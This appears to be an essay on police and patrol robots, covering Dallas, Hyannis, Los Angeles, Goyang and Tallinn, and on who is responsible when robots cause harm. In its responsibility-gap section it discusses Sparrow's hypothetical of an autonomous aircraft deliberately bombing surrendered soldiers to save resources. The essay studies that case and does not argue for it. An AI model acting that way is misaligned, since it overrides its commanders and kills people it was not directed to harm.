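On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police near the end of a march in Dallas against police killings of black men. He killed five officers, wounded nine other officers and two civilians, and took cover round a corner on the second floor of a community college. Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to him for four hours from about 30 feet away, according to Police1's 2026 retrospective, *Inside the Dallas ambush*. Anyone approaching Johnson would have had to walk down a hallway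 into rifle fire.

In *Standoff*, a book about the attack, Thompson (2020) traces the plan to Jeremy Borchardt, an explosives specialist on the police tactical (SWAT) team. Borchardt had already placed one of the team's robots in the hallway as a sentry, so that officers could watch its video from further back. He and his colleagues then considered ways to end the standoff. Tear gas was one option, but many officers had no gas masks, and Borchardt thought the gas would probably bring Johnson out shooting. They did not know Johnson's position well enough to fire through the wall. They could have put a shotgun on a robot, but it moved so slowly that Johnson might have disabled it first, whereas a robot with an explosive charge only had to get close.

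Borchardt suggested using a pound of explosive, and his sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused. The team normally used a few grams. In a confined hallway the pressure wave would bounce off the walls and floor, and they did not know how much stronger this would make the blast. Officers would also have to pull back, and Johnson might escape if the bomb failed. Borchardt replied that their orders already allowed deadly force with any available weapon. Hertel then agreed, told the team to start building the bomb, and had them ask an outside expert how much explosive to use and how far to retreat.

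Police chief David Brown made the final decision. WTVR's *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper* (2016) reports that he had asked his officers for a creative plan and they improvised one in 15 to 20 minutes. They put an explosive charge on a 790-pound bomb-disposal robot the department had bought in 2008. While Gordon kept Johnson talking, police moved the robot up to the other side of a brick wall from him. They then detonated the charge remotely and killed him, the first time an American police force had killed anyone with a robot.

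The robot was teleoperated, and people chose the target, the weapon and the moment. The officers found the outcome hard to predict mainly because of the explosive, though they also had some doubts about the hardware. In body-camera footage that the Dallas Observer describes, they discuss having a second robot ready in case the first "goes down again".

### What the inquiry settled

Brown accepted responsibility in public and said he would do the same again. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that a grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018. A grand jury decides only whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge, so its decision left open whether waiting would have been safer and whether police should be free to use a robot this way in future.

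The public had little information to judge those questions by. According to CBS News, officials had refused requests from the Associated Press and other media for the surveillance video and negotiation transcripts because the investigation was still open. Brown wrote about the decision in his autobiography, but said he had deliberately not looked at the investigative file. The body-camera footage came out in 2021, after a public records request. Accounts still differ even on simple facts such as the length of the negotiations, which WTVR gives as two hours and Police1 as four.

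Because the robot was not autonomous, it was very easy to identify who had made the decision, but the public still did not get the full explanation that accountability also requires. Accountability problems can therefore arise even when a robot does not direct itself.

Critics argued that police could have waited because Johnson was trapped. Hertel made a similar point that night when he told Borchardt that police had Johnson contained, although he was arguing against pulling officers back. But Johnson had said he had planted bombs elsewhere in the city, according to the Dallas Observer, and Gordon believes he might have charged at the officers. The disagreement is mostly about what Johnson would have done next, which even a perfect record of the robot's movements could not show.

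The tactic did not spread as quickly as many people had feared. Seven years later, the Dallas Observer found that armed police robots had hardly been in the news apart from a dispute in San Francisco, where the city approved and then withdrew permission for lethal robots in 2022. The newspaper suggested that the robots were too expensive, and suitable situations too rare, for the practice to become common. Dallas police told the newspaper that they still had the option.

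### How quadrupeds spread

The Massachusetts State Police became the first American police force to use the robot dog Spot when its bomb squad borrowed one for three months in 2019, according to WBUR (2019). By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, according to Bloomberg's *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025).

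That figure comes from Boston Dynamics and counts teams, so it doesn't show how often they send the robot out. How often teams use their robots varies a great deal. The sheriff's office in Camden County, New Jersey, used its robot dog in about 20 investigations in roughly a year, according to FOX 29's *Police robot dog controlled with Xbox controller can help with de-escalation*. Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics* mentions that police in Honolulu had left a $150,000 robot dog unused for three years.

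A person drives the robot in nearly all the American cases where the method of control is known. Kelly describes an officer who guides Spot with a tablet while watching live video, and Camden's officers use either a tablet or an Xbox controller. This is assisted teleoperation, as with New York's Digidog.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also plans to drive its robots remotely. *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency intended to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot without inviting competing bids. The funding document, quoted in NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026), refers to remote operation for inspection and hazard assessment. An official said the robots would not make arrests, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Goes Full RoboCop With $2 Million Mechanical Mutts*. Kelly gives a starting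 price of about $100,000, and about $250,000 for each of the Massachusetts robots with add-ons, so $2 million would buy about 8 to 20 robots.

The plan records what ICE intends to do but does not limit what the agency can do later. Spot can also repeat recorded routes by itself, so a change from remote driving to automatic patrol might need little more than a different setting and a new instruction to staff. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale do restrict weapons. CJTTEC's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a brief from a technology testing centre that works for the US Justice Department, reports that the company may remotely shut down a robot that an agency has armed. This gives the manufacturer some control over a police robot in the field. It is unclear how firmly the company would use that power, since it did not answer NHPR's questions about what happens when a customer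 breaks the terms.

European forces are at an earlier stage. Kelly lists Italy's national police and the Dutch defence ministry among Spot's users, but does not describe how either controls it. Athens has given its municipal police a robot dog that, according to HuffPost Greece, can climb stairs and send pictures from hard-to-reach places. It is unclear who or what steers the robot.

A three-month trial by Nottinghamshire Police in England uses a £24,000 robot with small wheels on its four legs. The robot sends video to a remote control with a range of a kilometre, and its software checks the camera images for weapons. An officer could therefore steer the robot throughout and still depend on software to identify who is armed.

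A robot's weapon alerts could often be wrong even if its detection software is fairly accurate. Suppose the software detects 90% of armed people and wrongly flags 5% of unarmed ones. In a crowd of 1,000 people with 10 armed, it would flag 9 armed people and about 50 unarmed ones, so only about 15% of its alerts would be correct. In a siege where half the people inside are armed, about 95% would be correct. These error rates are invented, but the example shows why results from siege exercises might not apply to street patrols. An officer who sends a robot into a building needs to know how often its alerts are wrong in that kind of place.

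### The robot that police lost in Hyannis

The best-known use of a police quadruped took place in Hyannis, Massachusetts, on 6 March 2024. A man had held his mother at knifepoint and fired at officers with a rifle. The Washington Times (2024) reports that police got the mother and other relatives out, leaving him barricaded in the house, although news reports often call this a hostage case. Police used the robot to find him.

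Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024) gives the fullest account. Trooper John Ragosa drove Spot through the top two floors and then into the basement, where the man came out of a bedroom with the rifle, knocked the robot over and started up the stairs. Ragosa used the robot's self-righting function and followed the man up the stairs with it. The man seemed surprised to see it, knocked it down again and raised the rifle. The radio link failed, and troopers later found that he had shot the robot three times. He also fired at a tracked PackBot outside and missed. Officers then put tear gas into the house, and he surrendered.

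Software worked out how the robot should stand up, but Ragosa decided that it should follow an armed man upstairs. CBS News' *Wounded Boston Dynamics robot may have saved "real dog" or officer* (2024) blurs this distinction by describing the robot as able to use the function to get up and follow him, which makes the pursuit sound like the robot's decision. A reader who understood it that way might blame the wrong party if a similar pursuit went badly.

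The State Police say the robot removed the need to send in officers or a real dog at that stage, and that it may have prevented an exchange of gunfire. This is plausible, because the man fired at the first thing that followed him upstairs. But officers might have achieved the same result, without damage to the robot, by staying outside and using tear gas sooner. Being followed by a machine may also have made him more likely to shoot. One incident is not enough evidence to choose between these possibilities.

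### Four deployments in Los Angeles

Los Angeles has one of the more detailed public records of police robot use, because the city council made regular reports a condition of accepting its robot, Spot. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025, when the city's SWAT team used Spot four times.

| Date | Task | What happened |
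|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Search a property after a police shooting | The robot opened one door, but a camera fault stopped it from opening another. Officers finished the search with a police dog. |
| 21 December 2024 | Look for a man wanted for an assault with a sword | The thermal camera showed possible body heat under a pile of belongings. The man came out and police arrested him. |
| 11 February 2025 | Check whether an armed man was in a shed | He came out with a pistol and fled. Police arrested him later. |
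| 27 March 2025 | Search a building after a police shooting and an arrest | The robot checked the route before officers went in. |

The report shows who decided what. The officer in charge at the scene and a senior commander both had to approve each deployment, and an operator then drove the robot. Of the two approvers, the report names only the senior commander.

The record is weaker evidence about performance. One fault in four deployments is compatible with a true fault rate from under 1% to about 80%. In three of the four cases, officers expected vegetation, debris or other obstacles to hinder a tracked robot, but they did not send one in to test this. The department also assessed its own deployments. It concluded that all four had followed its procedures, although the operator in February had not recorded the incident through the robot and the only footage came from his body camera.

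Los Angeles is much larger than Camden County but used its robot about a fifth as often. The approvals and the restriction to high-risk incidents may explain much of the gap, though the two forces may also count uses differently.

### Patrol robots that steer themselves

A patrol robot saves labour only if nobody has to drive it, so its designers have a strong reason to automate the steering. The wheeled Knightscope K5 is the most familiar American example. Isaacs and colleagues describe New York's plan to have one patrol Times Square and its subway station autonomously. The station was a limited test of autonomy because a police officer was supposed to accompany the robot. If crime had fallen during the pilot, it would have been hard to tell whether the robot or the officer was responsible.

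Supporters of the K5 have also claimed that crime fell in Huntington Park, a city in Los Angeles County that used one to patrol a park. Comparing crime before and after a robot arrives provides weak evidence, because the number of crimes in one small place varies a lot by chance. If a park averages 20 reported crimes every six months, the count has roughly a one in five chance of falling by at least 25% from one half-year to the next, even if the underlying rate stays the same.

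A city is most likely to buy a patrol robot after an unusually bad period, when crime would probably fall back towards its average anyway, so a fall after the purchase is weak evidence that the robot caused it. Offenders may also move a few streets away. A better test would randomly choose which of several similar parks get a robot, and would also count crimes in the surrounding streets. It would have to allow for the robot's cameras recording offences that nobody would otherwise have reported, which could make a useful robot appear ineffective.

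In February 2026, the South Korean city of Goyang introduced a self-driving robot called Polibot to patrol areas that fixed security cameras did not cover well. On 28 September, it drove into a folding table in a square outside Hwajeong station and broke about 20 flowerpots. 김 (2026) reports in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'* that the robot had failed to recognise the lower part of the table as an obstacle.

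Folding tables are common in public squares, so a designer could have foreseen that the robot might encounter one, though not when. This one was there for a campaign to promote local flowers and farm produce. A rule that keeps the robot a fixed distance from obstacles would not have helped, because it applies only to obstacles the robot detects. The robot sends video to a police control room, but this could have prevented the collision only if someone was watching and could stop the robot in time.

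The police said that insurance would pay for the damage, so it was clear who would cover the accident caused by the self-directed robot. The use of the remotely driven robot in Dallas left questions open for years, mostly because a death is much harder to justify than broken flowerpots are to compensate. The comparison suggests that the severity of the harm can matter more for accountability than whether a person or the robot was steering.

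### Why the driven robots tend to have legs

In these police records, people control most of the quadrupeds, while most of the robots that steer themselves have wheels. This probably has more to do with the robots' tasks than with whether they have legs or wheels. Police send quadrupeds into cluttered buildings during emergencies, where every situation is different and a mistake could kill someone. Patrol robots repeat similar routes on level ground, where wheels are cheaper and software works better.

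The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Biometric Update describes a Boston Dynamics quadruped that patrols 11 acres at a football stadium in Atlanta by itself, in 30-minute shifts. This is private security work, much more like a K5's than a SWAT team's. Conversely, bomb squads have driven tracked and wheeled robots for decades. If police start to use quadrupeds for routine patrols, the pattern may well disappear even if the hardware stays the same.

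### Does distance reduce violence?

Police can justify shooting someone when they reasonably believe their own lives are in danger. An operator in another room is not in danger, and losing a robot costs only money, so a robot can remove one of the main reasons to fire. CJTTEC's brief argues that robot dogs may reduce the need for force in some situations. NBC Los Angeles' *LAPD reports 2 more uses of its robotic dog* describes two uses that support this. In August 2023, the robot's arm dragged a rifle away from a man during negotiations. That November, officers placed the robot between a man on a bus and his gun. Police later arrested both men.

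The opposing argument is that force becomes more tempting when it carries no risk for the people who use it. An operator also sees the scene through a camera and may misjudge it. CJTTEC notes that some robot dogs have no two-way audio, so a suspect may be unable to surrender verbally or ask what the robot is about to do. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, warned after Dallas that extreme emergencies should not set the rules for ordinary situations. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union similarly told Good Morning America that remote force should remain limited to extraordinary cases.

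The Dallas case gives some support to both sides. Thompson's account suggests that the officers were willing to kill Johnson without the robot, because they had already considered shooting him through a wall. But they had rejected their other lethal options as too dangerous or too imprecise, and the robot gave them one they could accept. Without it, they might have waited or tried something that put more people at risk.

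The benefits in Los Angeles and Hyannis all came from unarmed robots. They are a good reason to send a robot in first, but they do not show that police should arm one. A robot can give police more time only if it arrives early enough, and in two of the four Los Angeles deployments, police had already fired before they sent the robot in.

Individual cases can't show whether robots reduce violence overall. Police tend to send robots to the most dangerous standoffs, so simply comparing standoffs with and without robots could make robots look harmful even if they help. Researchers would need to compare similar standoffs in places with and without access to a robot, including those where officers had a robot but didn't use it.

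### Public opinion and missing records

Much of the evidence about public opinion comes from protests and council meetings. The Los Angeles council voted 8 to 4 to accept its robot after more than an hour of public comment against it, according to ABC7's *LAPD 'robot dog'* (2023). New York police suspended their use of Spot in 2021 after a public backlash but later bought two of the robots. Opposition can change policy, but these reactions do not show what share of residents object, because people who come to a meeting usually feel more strongly than those who stay at home.

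A survey on police robot dogs would need a random sample of residents and very specific wording. The question "Should police use robot dogs?" could refer to a camera in a chemical spill, a patrol outside a school or a bomb in a hallway, and a person might sensibly answer differently for each. The wording should also specify who steers the robot, since many people may assume that it directs itself. The name could affect the answers too. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kelly that calling the machine a dog gives police technology an affectionate image. Camden's sheriff has invited children to name the county's robot.

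Residents also have trouble finding out how the robots perform. The journalist Todd Feathers asked the Massachusetts State Police for their deployment reports in April 2021 and received them after more than a dozen reminders (Feathers, 2021, *MSP Digidog reports*). The police had blacked out a description of an environment in which Spot might have difficulty functioning, arguing that disclosure would make them less prepared for emergencies there. That concern is reasonable if a gunman could exploit the weakness, but the redaction also prevents residents, and perhaps other police forces, from learning where the robot is likely to fail.

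Most of the available accounts of police robots come from the police, the manufacturer or news reports based on what they said. San Francisco police delayed a report on their military-style equipment for months, until a city supervisor formally demanded it, according to 48 Hills. An independent evaluator would need a list of every deployment, including uneventful ones, and the robot's own log of commands, automatic actions and lost connections. With the log from Hyannis, for example, an investigator could check which movements Ragosa commanded on the stairs and when the link failed.

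## Arguments about who is responsible

Some philosophers argue that if a robot learns and makes its own choices, there may be a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm it causes. Others think the gap is imaginary, or that the greater danger is blaming somebody who had little control. Courts and insurers can often decide who pays for an accident without settling who deserves blame.

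### The argument for a gap

The argument for a responsibility gap goes as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing.
2. The maker and the operator of a learning machine may lack both.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

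*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how responsibility works for ordinary machines. The manual lets the operator predict what the machine will do, so an operator who follows the manual takes on responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, as when a candle explodes instead of burning, the manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that go on learning in use, because no manual can describe behaviour that the machine has not learned yet. In one example, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops round the apartment and injures a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together and concludes that moral practice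 and legislation have to change, because society will not give up such machines.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers a narrower and more extreme case, in which an autonomous military aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that the programmers could not predict or control this choice, that the commanding officer's orders did not determine it, and that the machine can't suffer in a way that would make punishing it meaningful. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death.

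This conclusion does not easily apply to today's ground robots. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to artillery, where whoever decides to fire is responsible for shells that miss their target. Patrol and delivery robots are also much more like those shells than like an aircraft with its own motives.

### Foresight and the decision to deploy

Matthias's argument is strongest for a machine that changes its own behaviour after it is sold. Legged robots do not usually learn to walk this way. Engineers commonly finish training the locomotion controller in simulation, so the manufacturer can usually test the finished controller before selling the robot. Frey and colleagues, including Sparrow, describe some controllers that adapt to their surroundings as the robot walks, but this adaptation is much more limited than inventing a new gait.

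Experiments by Shi and colleagues on hidden failures showed that a finished controller can still surprise its maker. But even a manufacturer that can't tell when a robot will fall can expect that it sometimes will, and that a fall on a staircase could hurt someone below. Similarly, even without predicting AIBO's gallop, a manufacturer could foresee that a robot running round an apartment might hit a child. A speed limit would reduce that danger whatever gait the robot discovered.

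Matthias anticipates part of this reply, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without a proper warning, but arguing that there may be no safer machine to sell. Matthias also argues that statistics about how often a machine goes wrong are no guarantee against errors, and so do not help determine responsibility. The central disagreement is whether someone must foresee a particular accident to be responsible for it. If so, learning machines do create a large responsibility gap, but the gap is much smaller if foreseeing the risk is enough.

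The law of negligence generally works with risks. A well-known American test, the Hand formula, treats people as careless if they leave out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a delivery robot misreads a red light and causes a crash once in 100,000 crossings, and the average crash costs €50,000. P × L is then 50 cents per crossing. If a remote worker who earns €20 an hour needs 30 seconds to check the light, B is about 17 cents. The company should pay for the check, even though nobody can predict which crossing will go wrong.

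If the robot caused a crash only once in 500,000 crossings, P × L would be 10 cents, and leaving out the check would be reasonable by this test, even though a crash could still happen. These figures are invented, and the formula ignores whether it is fair to impose the risk on pedestrians who gain nothing from the delivery. But the example shows that a company can be at fault for an accident even if it could not have foreseen that particular one, and that some accidents will be nobody's fault.

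Remotely driven machines have blameless accidents too. In another of Matthias's examples, a NASA technician drives a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a signal that takes 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. *Find the Gap* objects more generally that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of what they do. If this were enough to remove responsibility, we could not make sense of holding people responsible for anything.

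Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that AI may cause some harms for which no one is to blame, but deny that this is a serious problem. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society tolerates this if the risk was as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comparison assumes AI can have standards of care like those established in bridge engineering, which is still an open question. This reply is somewhat persuasive for walking robots, because their international safety standard is still a draft.

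Sparrow raises a different objection, that the more freely a weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to hold the commanding officer responsible for its choices. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but are too young to be responsible for what they do. The comparison also suggests an answer to this objection, because a commander who sends children into battle has done something seriously wrong whatever each child does. A police chief who sends an unpredictable robot into a crowd could likewise be responsible for taking the risk.

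Sparrow could reply that this makes the chief responsible for taking a risk but not for the death, and that the victim's relatives are entitled to more. That demand is reasonable when a weapon selects people to kill, but for an accident on a pavement it goes beyond what people expect from a careful human driver.

### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener focuses on answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct. On this view, someone who helped to cause a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind is answerable for it, even if they did nothing wrong.

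Kiener's main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. It would still be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with the driver. The parents can demand to know what happened and whether the driver took care. Kiener extends this to everyone who contributed to a crash by a self-driving vehicle, including its engineers, testers and owner. The number of people involved does not excuse any of them, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity divided among them.

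It is less clear how much victims would gain from this. Kiener accepts that a person known to be blameless may only need to say that they did their best and that the failure was beyond their control. Fifteen people could give that answer without explaining to an injured passenger why a robot crossed the road. Someone also has to identify these people and compare their answers, which in practice takes a court or an investigator with access to the company's records.

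Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility before the machine acts, by agreeing to answer for whatever it does in exchange for a prestigious office. This weakens Sparrow's complaint about punishing officers for events they could not control, because the officers would have agreed to be held responsible.

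The exchange is fair only if the person can refuse it and gets something worthwhile in return. A police chief has status, a good salary and the power to keep a robot off the street. A remote worker who watches robots for an hourly wage has none of these, so a contract clause in which the worker accepts responsibility would be much harder to defend.

### Blame, payment and explanation

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the reasoning as a dilemma in which neither case leaves a gap. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame.

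This is persuasive about blame, since it is hardly a defect that nobody is punished when nobody behaved badly. But even if nobody deserves blame, an injured person may also reasonably want help with medical bills and an explanation of what went wrong.

Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility may be appropriate for some machines, and the philosopher Christian List has compared certain AI systems to group agents, such as organisations. These ideas challenge the claim that a machine cannot be responsible, but they make little practical difference to today's patrol and delivery robots. A robot owns nothing, so it can't compensate anyone, and people can already sue the company that runs it, which is itself a group agent.

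Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has run several problems together, and distinguish four gaps. Applied to ground robots, they are:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a harm, for example because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented a fall.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own part in what happened, as when an operator can't tell a bystander why the robot turned.
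- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because the police rely on software that its manufacturer keeps secret.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use the robot do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for another. Insurance can pay a victim without explaining what happened, and a full explanation may show that nobody was to blame. The gaps can also arise without machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations have long had the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The unanswered questions after the killing in Dallas are an example of a gap in public accountability.

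### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone", a danger that is almost the opposite of a responsibility gap. A nearby human operator takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

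Operators may even blame themselves. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, mentions an argument against putting steering wheels in fully self-driving cars. After a fatal crash, the person in the car might feel guilty for not taking the wheel, though nobody could have reacted in time.

People who supervise ground robots are in a similar position, because they may notice a failure too late to prevent harm. A stop button is a valuable safety measure, but it also lets a company say that a person could have prevented the accident. In the Arizona lawsuit over the reversing delivery robot, one defendant is an unidentified remote operator who may or may not have been steering.

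Sometimes the operator deserves the blame. Bliq attributed the July 2026 crash of its remotely driven taxi in Tallinn to human error, according to ERR News' *Estonia's first remotely operated taxi crash raises accountability questions*. The operator seems to have had real control over whether the taxi entered the junction.

To distinguish such a case from a moral crumple zone, an investigator would need to know what the operator's screen showed, how long the operator had to react, and whether the robot would have obeyed in time. The investigator would also need to know how many other robots the operator was watching and who chose that number. If one person was supervising 20 robots because the company would not pay for a second supervisor, the company probably deserves most of the blame for a missed warning.

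A responsibility gap can make a moral crumple zone more likely. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that people who cannot find a suitable target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. The operator is an easy choice, because there is usually a record of who was on duty.

### Who could be liable in Tallinn

Three kinds of legal claim are especially relevant to robot accidents. In negligence, the victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Employer liability makes an employer pay when an employee wrongfully harms someone in the course of their work.

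After the delivery robot's collision with a bus in Tallinn, the injured passengers can claim from the bus's insurer, so the main remaining legal question is who should reimburse the insurer. Xataka's *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin* reports that Estonian traffic law has covered delivery robots since 2017. The law treats whoever possesses the robot as its driver and requires liability insurance.

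It is not obvious which company that is. According to El Cronista, the robot belongs to Bolt. But Starship built it, and Starship's office team takes over when there is a problem. When the companies launched their service in Tallinn, Starship Technologies (2024) described it as combining Starship's robots with Bolt's expansion into delivery technology. Their contract might settle the question, but the injured passengers are unlikely to have seen it.

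| Possible defendant | What the claimant would try to prove | Useful evidence | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship, as manufacturer | The robot was defective | Camera images, light-sensor data, test results for that version of the software | Starship |
| The company running the fleet | It was careless to let the robot use that crossing unsupervised | Earlier incident reports, route approvals, staffing records, the contract | Starship and Bolt |
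| The remote supervisor | They missed a warning or gave a careless command | Timed log of alerts and commands | Starship |
| The city or its bus company | The driver braked carelessly, or the junction was confusing | Bus camera footage, traffic-light records, permission for the billboard | The city and its bus company |

The product liability claim looks strongest, because Starship has publicly acknowledged problems with the robot's signal reading and light sensor. The defect arose in manufacturing or maintenance if only this robot's sensor was faulty, but in the design if any Starship robot could have made the same mistake in the dark. The distinction should matter to other people who use that crossing, even though it may not matter to the passengers. Recordings from other robots at the same junction after dark could help show which kind of defect it was.

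A claimant can bring a negligence claim against the company that runs the fleet without showing that the robot was faulty. The claimant could argue that a reasonable company would have avoided the junction at night or had a person check the light. Starship rerouted its robots after the accident, which shows that it could avoid the junction, but not that it should have known to do so earlier. Records of previous misread signals would be much better evidence of that.

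The claim that the remote supervisor caused the collision has little basis, because nobody seems to have been supervising the robot until afterwards. This also makes employer liability harder to establish, since it depends on an employee having done something wrong. If the software made the mistake and every employee behaved properly, the claimant would have to show that the company itself was careless, for instance in how it staffed the office team.

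Asked about the taxi crash, lawyer Albert Linntam told ERR News that such cases ultimately depend on what the driver should have done differently. That question is straightforward when a person was driving with a joystick. When the law treats a company as the driver, a court has to ask what the company should have done in the days or months before the accident.

Claims against the city's side look weak. According to ERR News, the bus company has defended the driver's braking by saying that a more sudden stop would have had much worse consequences. Anyone blaming the lit billboard behind the traffic lights would have to explain why other road users could apparently tell that the light was red. A city log of the traffic lights could still be useful, because it would establish their colour without relying on Starship.

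### New European rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products. Xataka reports that it applies only to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The robot in the Tallinn accident was already in use, so it falls under the EU's 1985 rules. If Starship's planned expansion goes ahead, the new rules could soon cover much of its European fleet. For a while, robots that look the same and use the same pavements could fall under different liability rules.

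Including software may change less for robots than one would expect, because the old rules already cover a robot as a physical product. A robot that drives through red lights is arguably defective whether the fault is in its sensor or its code. The change is more useful when a separate company supplied the navigation software, because a victim can then also claim against that company.

The directive is also relevant to Matthias's argument, because courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. This will make it harder for a manufacturer to escape liability by arguing that the robot learned its dangerous behaviour later.

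The new rules on evidence may matter most. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company fails to do so. In accidents like the one in Tallinn, where the manufacturer holds most of the records, this presumption removes much of the advantage of keeping them secret.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to Xataka. Without the directive, someone who wants to sue a fleet company for careless supervision, rather than a manufacturer for a defective robot, still depends largely on national law. A victim in one country may therefore have much better access to the company's logs than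 a victim in another.

### Suing the police in the United States

People injured by American police face an additional obstacle, qualified immunity, which protects officers from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. In practice, courts look for an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued over injuries from a police dog that an officer released while the man was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on someone who is lying down, but the court decided that case was too different to help him.

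Robots are likely to make this problem worse, because each new attachment or use creates facts that no court has considered. The first person police injure with a particular kind of robot could therefore lose a lawsuit even if the officer acted unlawfully. Isaacs and colleagues expect more victims to sue manufacturers instead.

Isaacs and colleagues suggest that an officer who drives the robot and uses it to harm someone unlawfully should be liable for what it does, with the robot treated as the officer's agent. The victim may also be able to sue the city, which does not have qualified immunity. But in a federal civil-rights case, the victim would have to show that a city policy or custom led to the violation, because a city is not automatically liable for its officers' wrongdoing. The manufacturer might also be liable if it should have foreseen the misuse from a pattern of earlier cases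 and failed to add a lock that would have prevented it.

When a robot's software chose the harmful action, responsibility depends partly on whether the robot malfunctioned. Suppose a patrol robot on a suitable route runs into a bystander. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that courts could presume the manufacturer was at fault unless the victim was careless, and let the manufacturer use the robot's data to show otherwise. This would be a sensible rule because it would give the company best able to interpret the data a reason to disclose it.

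The police could still be liable for choosing a dangerous place to use the robot. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of New York's K5, a robot weighing nearly 400 pounds, in the Times Square subway station, where the platforms are narrow and people can fall onto the tracks. An accidental collision there would probably not violate anyone's constitutional rights, so the victim would generally have to sue for negligence under state law, which has its own immunities for public bodies.

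A hand-driven robot dog does not clearly belong to either group. When an officer drives one on a staircase, the officer chooses the route while the locomotion controller determines where the feet land. If the robot falls on someone, the victim might argue that the officer should have kept people clear, that the controller was defective, or both. A log showing only that the robot was in manual mode would not settle the question.

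A robot could also accomplish its task in a harmful way that nobody expected. Isaacs and colleagues imagine one that chases and detains a bank robber but injures bystanders. They suggest that the police and the manufacturer should perhaps both be liable, and that the liability of the police should increase with the robot's autonomy. This is the reverse of the usual proposal for self-driving cars, where responsibility moves from the driver to the manufacturer as the car does more of the driving.

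Their reason is that police work depends heavily on judging people, for example whether someone is lying or about to attack. In 2023 they saw no evidence that robots made these judgments better than officers, and they wanted the law to discourage police from automating them. The proposal is a good answer to the idea that autonomy dilutes accountability, because a department that chose to supervise less would be liable for more. But if the extra liability fell on the officer supervising the robot, it could create a moral crumple zone. Placing it on the department would be fairer and would probably make little difference to who pays, since police employers usually cover their officers' damages already.

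### Where a gap remains

A gap in blame remains when everyone took reasonable care and the robot still hurt someone. It is much smaller than Matthias feared, because most makers and operators can foresee the general risk and take precautions against it. People injured by American police can also face a gap in compensation. A major cause is qualified immunity, which can defeat a claim just as easily when an officer was controlling the robot directly.

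In Tallinn and Arizona, the main difficulty is proof. Existing law already allows claims against several possible defendants, but the companies hold most of the records that would show which claim is right. Even a complete log might not show why a neural network mistook one thing for another, because it would record only the network's inputs and outputs. A product liability claim could still succeed, since a claimant can show that a robot was unsafe without explaining every step of its processing.

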